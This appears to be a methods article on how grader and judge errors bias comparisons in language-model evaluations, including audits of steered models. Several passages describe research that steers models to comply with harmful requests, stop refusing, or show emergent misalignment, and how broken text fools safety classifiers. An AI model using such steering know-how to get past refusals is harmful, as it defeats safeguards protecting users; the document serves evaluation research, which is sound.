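Epidemiologists have studied this problem since at least the 1950s. They call errors "non-differential" when they are equally likely in the groups being compared and "differential" when they aren't. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, non-differential errors in measuring exposure usually make an effect look smaller. Differential errors can make it look smaller or larger. *The Effects of Misclassification*, a paper on medical screening, attributes most of the bias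 in a difference between two proportions to false positives, particularly to the gap between the two false-positive rates. That fits the formula, because most people screened for a disease don't have it.

A grader with high overall accuracy can still bias a comparison between two conditions if it makes more errors in one of them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which three annotators recorded adverse events and the true treatment effect was 1.0. The annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of about 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but each undercounted events in one group. The estimate was 0.37 when the undercounting was in the treatment group and 1.43 when it was in the control group.

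### Why the error rates change

Changing a model can change the kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each task and the agent's code, then decided whether the code solved the task. The benchmark's tests supplied the trusted labels. GPT-6 Sol's α ranged from 2% for one agent to 69% for another, and the other two judges' α varied even more.

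The judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. On the same tasks, they approved failed code from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. Li found the same trend in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, but that comparison also used the same tasks. HumorBench's grader also had a different α for each model, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

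Some of these "false positives" may be correct code, since OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's tests reject valid solutions. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 pieces of code that most of the judges accepted but the tests rejected. It disputed the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. So faulty tests probably don't explain the trend, unless GPT-5.5 misses the same errors as the judges.

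Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight, the judge found a significant improvement that the tests did not establish. For example, a new configuration of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of tasks solved by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4), but GPT-6 Sol's grades showed a gain of 9.6 points (3.2 to 16.0). In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests did establish. No judge confidently ranked a pair in the wrong order. The average error in the difference was 3.8 points, but half of the true differences were smaller than five points.

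One judge, GPT-6 Sol, confidently reversed a comparison on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the retail tasks, an automatic check of the final database put GPT-4o's success rate 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol put it 17.8 points above. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it much less often, but the database check ignored it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its explanations for failing Claude's successful conversations and in none of its explanations for failing GPT-4o's. The judge was applying a stricter standard than the database check, and this affected Claude more because it broke the rule more often.

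The error rates can also differ between conditions when the grader treats both alike on every prompt. Suppose a grader passes 5% of wrong answers to 50 easy prompts and 25% of wrong answers to 50 hard ones. If a baseline gets 40 of each wrong, the grader's α is 15%. If a new condition gets only 10 easy prompts wrong but still gets 40 hard ones wrong, α rises to 21%, because most of the remaining wrong answers are to hard prompts.

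Hiding the name of the condition from the grader doesn't prevent grader error from differing between conditions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement, hid the name but still lists errors that depend on the condition as a limitation, because the grader reads the conversation itself.

### Six prompts about things that don't exist

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, by Ancil Crayton, tests how grader error affects real comparisons. Six models answered 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. For example, one follow-up prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while another insisted that the film existed and asked for a direct answer. The grader was meant to flag unsupported claims about the invented subjects, so a false positive was a suitably cautious reply that it labelled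 as a fabrication.

The grader applied fixed rules and sent ambiguous replies to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral Large 3 supplied the trusted labels. Crayton audited the grader on three sets: 550 replies weighted towards difficult cases, a representative set of 288 replies, and 300 matched cases.

Researchers often summarise a grader's accuracy with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

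The representative audit contained 48 replies from each condition, eight per model. The grader's pooled F1 was 0.916, where 1 is perfect. The table breaks this score down by condition, with F1 calculated from the published counts.

| Condition | Replies without a fabrication | False positives | α | F1 | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 21 | 7 | 33.3% | 0.89 | +14.6 |
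| Soft cue | 38 | 1 | 2.6% | 0.78 | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 25 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.98 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 32 | 3 | 9.4% | 0.88 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 28 | 5 | 17.9% | 0.89 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.98 | +2.1 |
| All | 164 | 18 | 11.0% | 0.92 | +4.9 |

F1 is a poor guide to α because it leaves out true negatives. The soft-cue condition has the lowest α but also the lowest F1, because the grader missed three of its ten fabrications. Even reporting F1 by condition wouldn't reveal the problem, because the spontaneous and existence conditions have almost the same F1 but signed errors 10 points apart.

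The differences in α could be due to chance. A test of whether all six were equal gave a p-value of 0.11, and the largest gap between two conditions had a p-value of 0.16 after adjusting for the 15 possible pairs. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in α, at rates of around 20% to 30%, would take about 292 replies without a fabrication in each condition. Since 57% of the audited replies had no fabrication, an auditor would have to label about 510 replies per condition to get that many.

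### The same cases in both conditions

In a matched audit, the auditor doesn't need to estimate α and β. The auditor obtains trusted labels for the same cases in both conditions, calculates the difference between conditions using the grader's scores and again using the labels, and subtracts the second difference from the first. This estimates how much the grader's signed error differs between the conditions. Because both conditions use the same cases, differences in case difficulty can't explain the result.

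Crayton used 300 combinations of a model and a question, 50 per model. In each, Crayton tried four alternative follow-ups to the model's first reply. "Certainty only" expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. "Confidence" also stated that the thing asked about existed and requested an answer without hedging. "Existence and directness" told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. The fourth follow-up was the neutral request. The table shows the differences in fabrication rate, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

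| Comparison | Grader | Trusted labels | Grader minus trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only − neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) |
| Confidence − neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) |
| Confidence − existence and directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) |

The first effect shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3, with an interval that includes zero. A study that relied on the grader would have reported that expressing certainty makes models fabricate more, but the trusted labels don't establish this. The other two effects kept their direction.

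The last column shows that the grader overstated the first effect, relative to Mistral's labels. The previous column's interval for the effect doesn't establish this, because an interval that includes zero could simply mean that the sample is small.

Those labels are the study's main weakness, since no person checked them. A second model, MiniMax M3, labelled the same 1,200 replies, and its labels differed from Mistral's on 4.75% of them. MiniMax's labels give a first effect of 2.3 points, which supports the conclusion that the grader overstated it. But they give a second effect of 10.7 points, close to the grader's 11.3, so whether the grader overstated that effect depends on which model's labels are correct. If the trusted fabrication rate could be wrong by five points in either direction in each condition, only the third effect would be sure to keep its sign.

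### Difficult cases and an attempted correction

The audit of 550 replies oversampled replies to the insistent prompts and replies that the rules had sent to DeepSeek. This helped to find failures, but it made the grader look much worse, with a pooled F1 of 0.67. Precision was 63% in this audit and 97% in the representative one for the authority condition, 67% and 96% for the neutral condition, and 68% and 79% for the spontaneous condition.

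The change differed across conditions. Authority had the second-lowest precision of the six conditions in the hard-case audit and the highest in the representative audit. Many of the intervals overlap, so the exact order means little, but an auditor who compared conditions by hard-case precision could easily misjudge where the grader is less reliable.

Grader error can also differ between conditions when only some replies go to a second grader. Suppose the rules have no signed error and the judge, used as the second grader, has a signed error of +10 points. If 20% of replies go to the judge in one condition and 50% in the other, the overall signed errors are +2 and +5 points. The comparison is off by 3 points, even though each grader's signed error is the same in both conditions.

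Crayton also tried to correct the confidence–neutral comparison by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each condition separately, with α and β from the representative audit. The correction reduced the grader's difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the trusted labels gave 7.0. The 95% interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to be useful, mainly because each condition had only 48 labelled replies. The estimated α for the confidence condition, 5 out of 28, also implied a signed error of about 9.5 points in the matched cases, where the observed error was 4.0.

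Using one condition's grader error rates to correct the other's results can be worse than making no correction, as Fiedler showed for two models. In Li's coding comparisons, doing so raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### A protocol for checking a comparison

Crayton recommends seven steps for each difference that a study intends to report.

1. Before seeing any results, define the property, both prompts, the models and cases that the claim covers, and how much grader error in the difference is tolerable.
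2. Draw a random or balanced sample containing the same cases in both conditions. Keep any sample of difficult cases separate.
3. Hide the hypotheses and the grader's verdicts from the labellers, and have two of them label some of the same outputs independently.
4. Publish all four outcome counts for each condition. If some outputs go to a second grader, publish the counts for each grader too.
5. On the matched cases, estimate the difference according to the grader, the difference according to the trusted labels, and the gap between the two.
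6. Keep the claim only if both prompts test the same thing, the audit measured errors in each condition, the audited cases represent the target, and the matched result meets the standard set in advance. If the result supports only a weaker standard, such as the direction of the effect, weaken the claim. If a reliable matched audit contradicts the claim, reject it.
7. Repeat the check after any change to the prompts, grader, models or labellers.

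The sixth step also covers comparisons that no audit can fix. The existence prompt allowed models to answer hypothetically, so a model that gave a detailed reply might only have been following instructions. On 100 matched pairs, the trusted labels showed 15 points more fabrication in the authority condition, with an interval well above zero. Crayton still set this result aside because the two prompts asked for different things.

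Crayton developed the protocol from data already collected, so the study doesn't show how well it works when a team follows it from the start.

### What a matched audit costs

Crayton's matched audit needed 2,400 labels, with two labellers for each of 300 cases in each of four conditions. Comparing only two conditions would need 1,200 labels, or 600 with one labeller. Even then, the margin of error on the difference in signed error would be about six points if the cases were similar to Crayton's. Crayton suggests starting with an audit large enough to determine the direction of the effect, and adding labels for a correction only if the study needs one.

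Li calculates how many tasks an auditor has to label to detect a true difference of five points between two versions of an agent with 80% power. On a 300-task benchmark where the versions get different results on a quarter of the tasks, the auditor has to label both outputs on about 217 tasks, or 434 outputs. Using PPI++ to combine those labels with a judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks reduces the number only to about 202 tasks. The judge's verdicts help so little because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison, and the judges in Li's data were less accurate on those.

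These numbers apply to a difference on those 300 tasks. To draw a conclusion about future tasks of the same kind, the auditor would need about 778 labelled tasks, or 613 if they also used the judge.

### When a pooled audit is enough

A pooled audit is enough if the study reports only one overall rate and the audit sample has the same mix of conditions as the study. It can also be enough for comparing conditions if the grader makes very few mistakes. If an audit covers two conditions equally and the grader is wrong about a share e of all outputs, the signed errors of the two conditions can differ by at most 2e. The difference reaches 2e when all the false positives are in one condition and all the false negatives are in the other.

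If the grader makes 3 mistakes on 300 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% interval for e extends to 2.9%, so unequal errors could account for at most about 6 points of the reported difference. If the reported gain were 20 points, the true gain would be at least 14 points, before allowing for sampling error in the scores. In the example at the start of this section, the grader is wrong on 8% of the outputs, so unequal errors could create a difference of up to 16 points. A pooled audit therefore couldn't rule out that the six-point gain was false.

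Pooling more conditions weakens the limit that the overall error rate puts on a false difference between two of them, because all the errors could be in those two. With six conditions of equal size, a pooled error rate of e allows a false difference of up to 6e. The grader in Crayton's representative audit was wrong about 22 of 288 replies, or 7.6%, so the pooled result would have allowed a false difference of up to 46 percentage points between two conditions.

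## Grading the text of a steered model

An unsteered model usually makes its mistakes in fluent prose, but a strongly steered one may ignore the question, repeat a phrase or produce no readable text. A grader that is accurate on ordinary replies can still pass these outputs, so steering can change the grader's error rates even when the prompts and the grader stay the same.

### Building and adding a steering vector

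At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a second list, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many steering methods, including a common three-step method called difference-in-means.

1. Collect examples that show the target behaviour and examples that don't. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 examples. Half were replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary replies from the model they planned to steer.
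2. Run the model on both sets, average the activations of each set at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first. Features that both sets share, such as ordinary grammar, largely cancel out.
3. While the model generates its reply, add λ times this difference, v, to the activations h at that layer: h′ = h + λv.

Many papers write α for the strength, but here α is the false-positive rate and λ is the strength.

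Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (0.9, 0.2) with the concept and (0.1, 0.4) without it, v is (0.8, −0.2). With λ = 1, activations of (0.3, 0.5) become (1.1, 0.3), which is close to the average with the concept. With λ = 10, they become (8.3, −1.5). The later layers then receive inputs unlike those they handled in training, which probably explains why the text breaks down.

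The result also depends on where the activations come from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished replies that already showed the behaviour.

The same steering strength λ can have a mild effect in one experiment and ruin the text in another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the maximum λ for each setup at the point where most replies began to break down. For a small Gemma model, this maximum was 3 when they steered every token and 50 when they steered only the last token of the prompt.

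### From too weak to too strong

The invented replies below show what can happen as λ increases. The question is "How can I sleep better?", the target concept is coffee, and the goal is a reply that answers the question and mentions coffee.

| λ | Reply | Mentions coffee | Has the property sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Keep a regular bedtime and dim the lights an hour before." | No | No |
| 1 | "Keep a regular bedtime and have your last coffee before noon." | Yes | Yes |
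| 2 | "Coffee is one of life's pleasures. Start with fresh beans." | Yes | No |
| 4 | "coffee the coffee of coffee coffee the coffee" | Yes | No |

A grader that only checks for coffee passes the last three replies, two of them wrongly. It produces almost no false positives on the unsteered model, whose wrong replies rarely mention coffee. But nearly all of a strongly steered model's wrong replies mention it, so steering can raise α from almost 0 to almost 1.

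This can lead an evaluator to set the steering strength λ too high. Suppose that at a moderate λ, 40 of 100 replies answer the question and mention coffee, 20 mention coffee without answering, and 40 don't mention it. The grader's score is 60%, but the true rate is 40%. At a higher λ, all 100 replies mention coffee but only 10 answer the question. The score rises to 100% while the true rate falls to 10%.

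The training examples can contribute to this problem. Gao and colleagues produced examples containing the target concept by instructing the model to mention it "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". A vector built from such replies may partly encode ignoring the question.

### Broken text that a safety classifier counts as success

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) presents HiDRA, a method that uses a random matrix and a simple function to map a model's activations into a larger space, adds the steering vector there, and maps the result back. The researchers tested whether HiDRA made models comply with 100 harmful requests, and they used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to determine which replies counted as successes.

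Pham and colleagues compared five functions on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Three scored 89% or 90%, while "cube" and "cubic" scored 95% and 99%. When they read the replies, they found that the two highest-scoring functions often produced degenerate text, with words or phrases repeated near the end. They suggest that these functions don't control the added change when the method maps the activations back.

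An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have chosen the version that scored 99%. A significance test wouldn't have helped, because if each score came from one run of 100 requests, the difference between 99% and 90% has a p-value of about 0.01.

Some of those passes may still be correct, because a reply can comply with a request before it starts repeating itself. Such a reply is a correct pass if success only means that the model didn't refuse, but a false positive if the reply must also be coherent throughout. The classifier's scores can't separate these cases, so someone has to label the replies under a stated rule.

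### How coherence falls as strength increases

Broken text can also make a model look safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied whether steering can reproduce "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow unsafe task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They trained a copy of a model on insecure code and ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 prompts. They used the average difference in activations as the steering vector, which they added to the original model.

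They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply for harmfulness and scored its coherence from 0 to 100. A reply counted as a success only if it was harmful and its coherence score was above 50. The table shows three of the five strengths they tested on Qwen3.5-27B, with the vector added at the first 16 layers.

| λ | Coherent replies | Mean coherence score | Replies both harmful and coherent |
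|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 94 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 63 (20%) | 26 | 40 (12.8%) |
| 5 | 4 (1%) | 4 | 0 |

The success rate peaked at 37.4% with λ = 2.5, between the first two rows of the table. It was close to zero at λ = 1, where the model still wrote coherent replies but almost never complied, and at λ = 5, where it wrote almost nothing readable. One reply at λ = 3 began with the same formatting marker four times, and one at λ = 5 began with a line break and end-of-text markers. Cao and colleagues warn that the low score at high strength doesn't mean safe behaviour has returned.

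The coherence counts make a score of zero easier to interpret. A vector from a model trained on secure code, added at four middle layers, also produced no harmful replies to these requests, but all 313 replies were coherent. Unlike the zero at λ = 5, this result is evidence that the vector didn't cause harmful compliance.

The measured success rate also depends on the denominator. At λ = 3, steering produced coherent, harmful replies to 40 of the 313 prompts. Cao and colleagues divide by all 313, which gives 12.8%. Someone who first discarded the incoherent replies would divide by the remaining 63 and could report 63%, even though steering had succeeded on the same 40 prompts.

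Small differences in success rate between settings may mean little, even with a coherence condition. Steering at layers 22 to 25 with λ = 3 has a success rate of 23.3% in the main results but 33.6% in a comparison of layers that apparently used the same settings.

### Ways to keep broken text out of the score

Gao and colleagues use a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to mark each reply as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, so an evaluator can track steering separately from broken text. In their experiments, the share of replies related to the concept generally rose and then fell as λ increased, while the corrupted share kept rising.

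A second remedy is to count a reply as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and is coherent. Cao and colleagues do this, as do Ye and colleagues, who use Qwen2.5-14B as the judge. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) does the same for models steered to refuse harmless requests and to stop refusing other requests.

The coherence condition matters most when steering is meant to remove a behaviour. Suppose that 50 prompts normally produce refusals and that steering leads to 20 coherent answers, 20 refusals and 10 broken replies. A grader that checks only for refusals would count the broken replies as successes and report a 60% success rate. With the coherence condition, the rate is 40%. Wang and colleagues also publish the share of incoherent replies, so readers can see whether a low score comes from failed steering or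 broken text.

Wu and colleagues use a combined score. A judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three:

overall score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 has a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.5. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, because the harmonic mean is zero whenever any score is zero. An ordinary average would give the second reply 1.33, even though it failed completely on one measure.

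The next table applies the three rules to the earlier coffee replies and to one new reply that gives bad advice. It shows the verdicts of a judge that follows the written rules exactly. The middle column uses Ye and colleagues' rule, which requires text to be normal and readable.

| Reply | Three labels | Concept present and text readable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep a regular bedtime and have your last coffee before noon." | Target | Pass | 2 |
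| "Coffee is one of life's pleasures. Start with fresh beans." | Target | Pass | 0 |
| "coffee the coffee of coffee coffee the coffee" | Corrupted | Fail | 0 |
| "Drink a strong coffee at bedtime to sleep more deeply." | Target | Pass | 2 |

All three rules reject the broken reply, but only the harmonic mean rejects the fluent reply that ignores the question. Cao and colleagues' coherence score might also reject it, because their judge assesses whether a reply makes sense given the prompt. None of the rules checks whether the advice is true.

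A separate label also depends on how much text the judge receives. Gao and colleagues limited replies to 32 tokens, about two sentences. That is long enough to show immediate collapse but too short to show repetition that starts near the end of a longer reply, as in the HiDRA experiment.

Adding a coherence check doesn't correct a lenient check for the behaviour itself. On the 313 harmful requests, Cao and colleagues' judge checks whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A non-refusal counts as harmful if either rating is above 1, so a vague but coherent reply could pass. On their second benchmark, a reply counts only if it gets the highest of five harmfulness scores, so the two success rates don't measure quite the same thing.

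Using the same model for both checks can also weaken the protection, because the model may make both mistakes on the same replies. Cao et al., Ye et al. and Wang et al. each used one model for both checks in their main experiments.

With a harmonic mean, a one-point error matters far more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. If a judge gives 2, 2 and 1 to a reply that deserves 2, 2 and 0, the overall score rises from 0 to 1.5. Averaging across replies also makes it impossible to tell how many of them worked. Difference-in-means steering averaged 0.239 in *AxBench*, which could mean that 12% of replies scored 2 and the rest zero, or that 24% scored 1 and the rest zero.

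### Choosing the strength with the same grader

Researchers usually try several steering strengths and keep the one with the best score. This favours strengths where the grader happens to make more false positives. Suppose an evaluator tries 14 strengths with 20 replies each, every reply is wrong, and the grader has a false positive rate (α) of 10%. If its errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one strength scores 25% or more.

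Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions for each concept and scoring it on the other half. Ye and colleagues report the best score from their search, and acknowledge that it may overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. When they repeated part of the analysis with separate questions for choosing the setting and testing it, their preferred sources of activations still did better.

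New questions remove the effect of luck but not the grader's bias. If the grader regularly passes off-topic replies at high λ, it will pass them on the new questions too, and the wrong strength will again score highest.

### How researchers validated these graders

Gao and colleagues' validation provides direct evidence about false positives. One person labelled 102 outputs by the same rules as the judge and agreed with it on 94% of them. The paper gives precision and recall for each label, which imply the following counts, apart from a small rounding difference.

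| Judge's label | Outputs | Person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 21 |
| Target concept | 26 | 25 |
| Corrupted | 51 | 50 |

The judge passed one of the 75 outputs that the person said lacked the target concept, which gives an α of 1.3% (95% interval 0.2% to 7%). The sample included at least one output for each of about 100 concepts, so the researchers can have added only a few more to balance the labels, and weighting would barely change the estimate. The judge therefore seems to pass broken text only rarely.

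But the person and the judge followed the same rule, which counts any reply that "contains or relates to the target concept" as a success. Both would have accepted the reply about fresh coffee beans, so their agreement can't reveal that kind of error. The study also had only one annotator, so it can't show how often people would disagree. The published results combine all steering strengths, so they don't give a separate error rate for unsteered text.

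Ye and colleagues checked their judge against independent labels on a stratified sample and report high agreement. Agreement alone doesn't show how many of the errors were wrong passes, as the earlier comparison of a lenient and a strict grader showed. It also doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on unsteered, weakly steered and strongly steered replies.

For a judge that gives ratings, like the one in *AxBench*, an evaluator might report how strongly its ratings correlate with people's, but that doesn't provide a false-positive rate either. If people's average ratings for three replies are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the judge's ratings are 1, 1.5 and 2, the correlation is perfect even though each of the judge's ratings is a full point too high.

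An audit for a steering experiment should therefore include replies at λ = 0 and at each strength the evaluator plans to report, and give the four outcome counts at each strength. Labellers should read complete replies and record separately whether the concept is present, whether the reply answers the question and whether the text is coherent. These labels would show which part of the grader's rule fails as λ increases.

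### Why agreement with a second grader isn't enough

Ye and colleagues also rescored all their outputs with a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, and the main differences between sources of activations remained. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of the first judge, but it doesn't show how often either judge is wrong.

Two graders that look only for the word "coffee" would agree on all four replies in the first table, giving a kappa of 1, yet both would wrongly pass two of the three replies that lack the property. Real judges are more sophisticated, but they can share a bias toward text that is full of the target concept, and they share any fault in the rule the evaluator gives them. In the HiDRA experiment, a second safety classifier with a similar definition of harm might also have rated the version that scored 99% as better. Pham and colleagues discovered the problem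 by reading the replies.

An evaluator can test for some of these shared errors before collecting human labels by giving the graders replies with known flaws. One set could repeat the target concept without forming a sentence. Another could pair fluent replies that mention the concept with unrelated questions. A third could start with a good answer and then repeat its last phrase many times. The first two sets should always fail if a passing reply must answer the question coherently, and the third should fail if the whole reply must be coherent. If two graders both pass many of the same replies that should fail, their agreement on those replies comes from a shared mistake.

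## Comparing steered with unsteered outputs

A steering experiment runs one model on the same prompts with and without an added steering vector. Because steering can change the grader's signed error, the difference in the grader's scores may not match the vector's real effect on the outputs.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gave an early list of requirements for these comparisons. Evaluators should test steering in free text, account for the probabilities the model assigns to its words, use a measure that works across behaviours, and compare the results with a baseline such as the unsteered model. The list doesn't include measuring how often the grader is wrong.

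### The order of the steps

A comparison that also allows for grader error could go as follows.

1. Run the unsteered model on candidate prompts and check that it leaves enough headroom for the behaviour.
2. Divide the prompts at random into a tuning set and a test set.
3. Choose λ and the layer on the tuning set. Before opening the test set, write down these settings, the token limit and the rule for unfinished replies.
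4. Generate new replies to every test prompt from the unsteered model, the steered model and the model with a control vector. Use the same instructions, sampling settings and token limit each time.
5. Remove the condition names, shuffle the replies and grade them.
6. Draw a random sample of test prompts, and have people label the replies to them from both the steered and the unsteered model.

The fourth step requires new replies because an evaluator may have used the old ones to pick prompts. Suppose the unsteered model has a 50% chance of passing each prompt, and the evaluator keeps only the prompts it failed. If the evaluator reused those failed replies as the baseline, the unsteered model would score 0%. A model steered with a useless vector would score about 50% on the same prompts, which would look like a gain of about 50 percentage points.

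Shuffling protects against changes during grading. If the evaluator grades all the unsteered replies first and the supplier then upgrades the judge, the upgrade affects only the steered replies. People's standards can also drift over a long labelling session. Removing the condition names doesn't always hide which replies were steered, since a grader who sees coffee mentioned in every sentence can tell that the model was steered towards coffee.

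### Choosing λ

Evaluators often compare the unsteered model's single score with the steered model's best score across several steering strengths. Suppose an evaluator tries nine strengths on 100 prompts each, and the true success rate is 40% with or without steering. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the nine will be about 7 points too high on average, so a useless vector will appear to help. Testing the chosen strength on new prompts removes this advantage.

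New prompts don't remove the grader's bias, so the highest score may still go to a steering strength whose replies the grader overrates. To avoid choosing that strength, the evaluator can first have people label a sample of tuning replies at the two or three highest-scoring strengths.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce SteerScope, a set of tests for steering methods, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tried up to 14 strengths per method and kept the one with the best average judge score on their full set of English evaluation prompts. They concede that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. Luck probably raised the scores only a little, because each average covers about 5,000 replies, but averaging over more replies doesn't reduce a consistent error by the judge.

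Another option is to choose λ without a judge. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* with multiple-choice questions, so the judge's errors on free text couldn't affect λ. However, the best λ for multiple choice may not be the best for free text.

### Settings frozen before the test

Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), refusal and hallucination. The method, contrastive activation addition, is a version of difference-in-means that uses paired answers.

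For each behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to build the steering vector and a second to choose the layer. To limit side effects, Raj then chose the strength that moved the behaviour furthest without lowering accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 points, after allowing for sampling error. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions.

Steering shifted the average probability of the intended answer by 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Every chosen setting had met its side-effect limit on the selection questions, but on new questions only 44 of 55 met the 3-point limit and only 9 of 24 met the 1-point limit. Choosing the strongest setting that passes favours settings that passed by luck. Raj adds that the 1-point limit is sensitive to sampling error, so some failures to meet it may not reflect a real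 loss of ability.

The next test, on free text, used the frozen settings with the 3-point limit. Each model answered 24 prompts per behaviour in three conditions: steered away from the behaviour, unsteered and steered towards it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, with the model's identity and the condition hidden. After exclusions, 828 replies remained, in 276 triplets.

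| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy score moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score. But when the model only had to choose between two answers on TruthfulQA, the same hallucination vectors shifted results as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. The intervals for all seven excluded zero.

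The hallucination result has at least two possible explanations. Pushing the activations in either direction may make a model's factual claims less reliable, or the judge may give higher hallucination scores to text that steering has disturbed. Raj didn't check the judge against human labels, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

In one of Raj's published examples, a model steered away from refusal was asked how to avoid paying taxes. It began with "I can't provide information on that" and then gave tips for reducing a tax bill. A grader that searches for refusal phrases would wrongly count this reply as a refusal. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such replies are.

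### Replies that never end

Some steered replies hit the token limit. Raj first allowed 2,056 tokens, then reran unfinished replies with a limit of 4,096. If any reply in a triplet still didn't end, Raj removed the whole triplet before judging to keep the three conditions matched. This removed 12 of the 288 triplets.

All 12 unfinished replies came from steered versions of Llama 3.1. Seven came from steering away from refusal (29% of the prompts in that condition) and five from steering towards hallucination (21%). Removing the affected triplets therefore hides a fault that steering caused, although Raj reports the counts separately.

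The missing scores can't reverse the result for steering away from refusal. Steering lowered the average score by 0.37 over the 89 refusal triplets that remained. Even if it had raised the score by the maximum of 4 points on all seven missing prompts, the average change over 96 prompts would still be −0.05. The result for steering towards hallucination is less secure, because the average rose by only about 0.22 over 91 triplets and the five missing ones could reduce that increase to about zero. Both calculations weight every triplet equally.

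Whether to include unfinished answers in the denominator depends on the claim, as it does for incoherent replies. If the claim is that steering produces usable answers, an unfinished answer counts as a failure. If the claim is only about finished answers, the evaluator can exclude any triplet that contains an unfinished one, but should report how many replies were unfinished in each condition.

A short token limit hides both this problem and repetition that starts late in a reply. Yang and colleagues stopped replies at 128 tokens in their tests of concept, relevance and fluency, and told the fluency judge to ignore whether a reply was complete.

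### Control vectors

Adding any large vector may change a model's behaviour, so researchers also test vectors that shouldn't carry the intended meaning. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the real one, because a longer vector disturbs the model more. The coffee vector in the earlier example, (0.8, −0.2), has a length, or norm, of √(0.8² + 0.2²), about 0.82. A random vector of (−0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so the researcher multiplies it by 1.65 to get a norm-matched control of about (−0.49, 0.66).

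A label-shuffled control uses the same examples as the real vector. The researcher randomly swaps which answer in each pair counts as showing the behaviour, then averages the differences as before. This keeps the topic and style of the examples but should remove the consistent direction from answers without the behaviour to answers with it.

Raj also matched random vectors to the real vector by how much they disturbed the model on prompts about other behaviours. Raj measured this disturbance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering, and adjusted each random vector until its divergence was within 10% of the real vector's.

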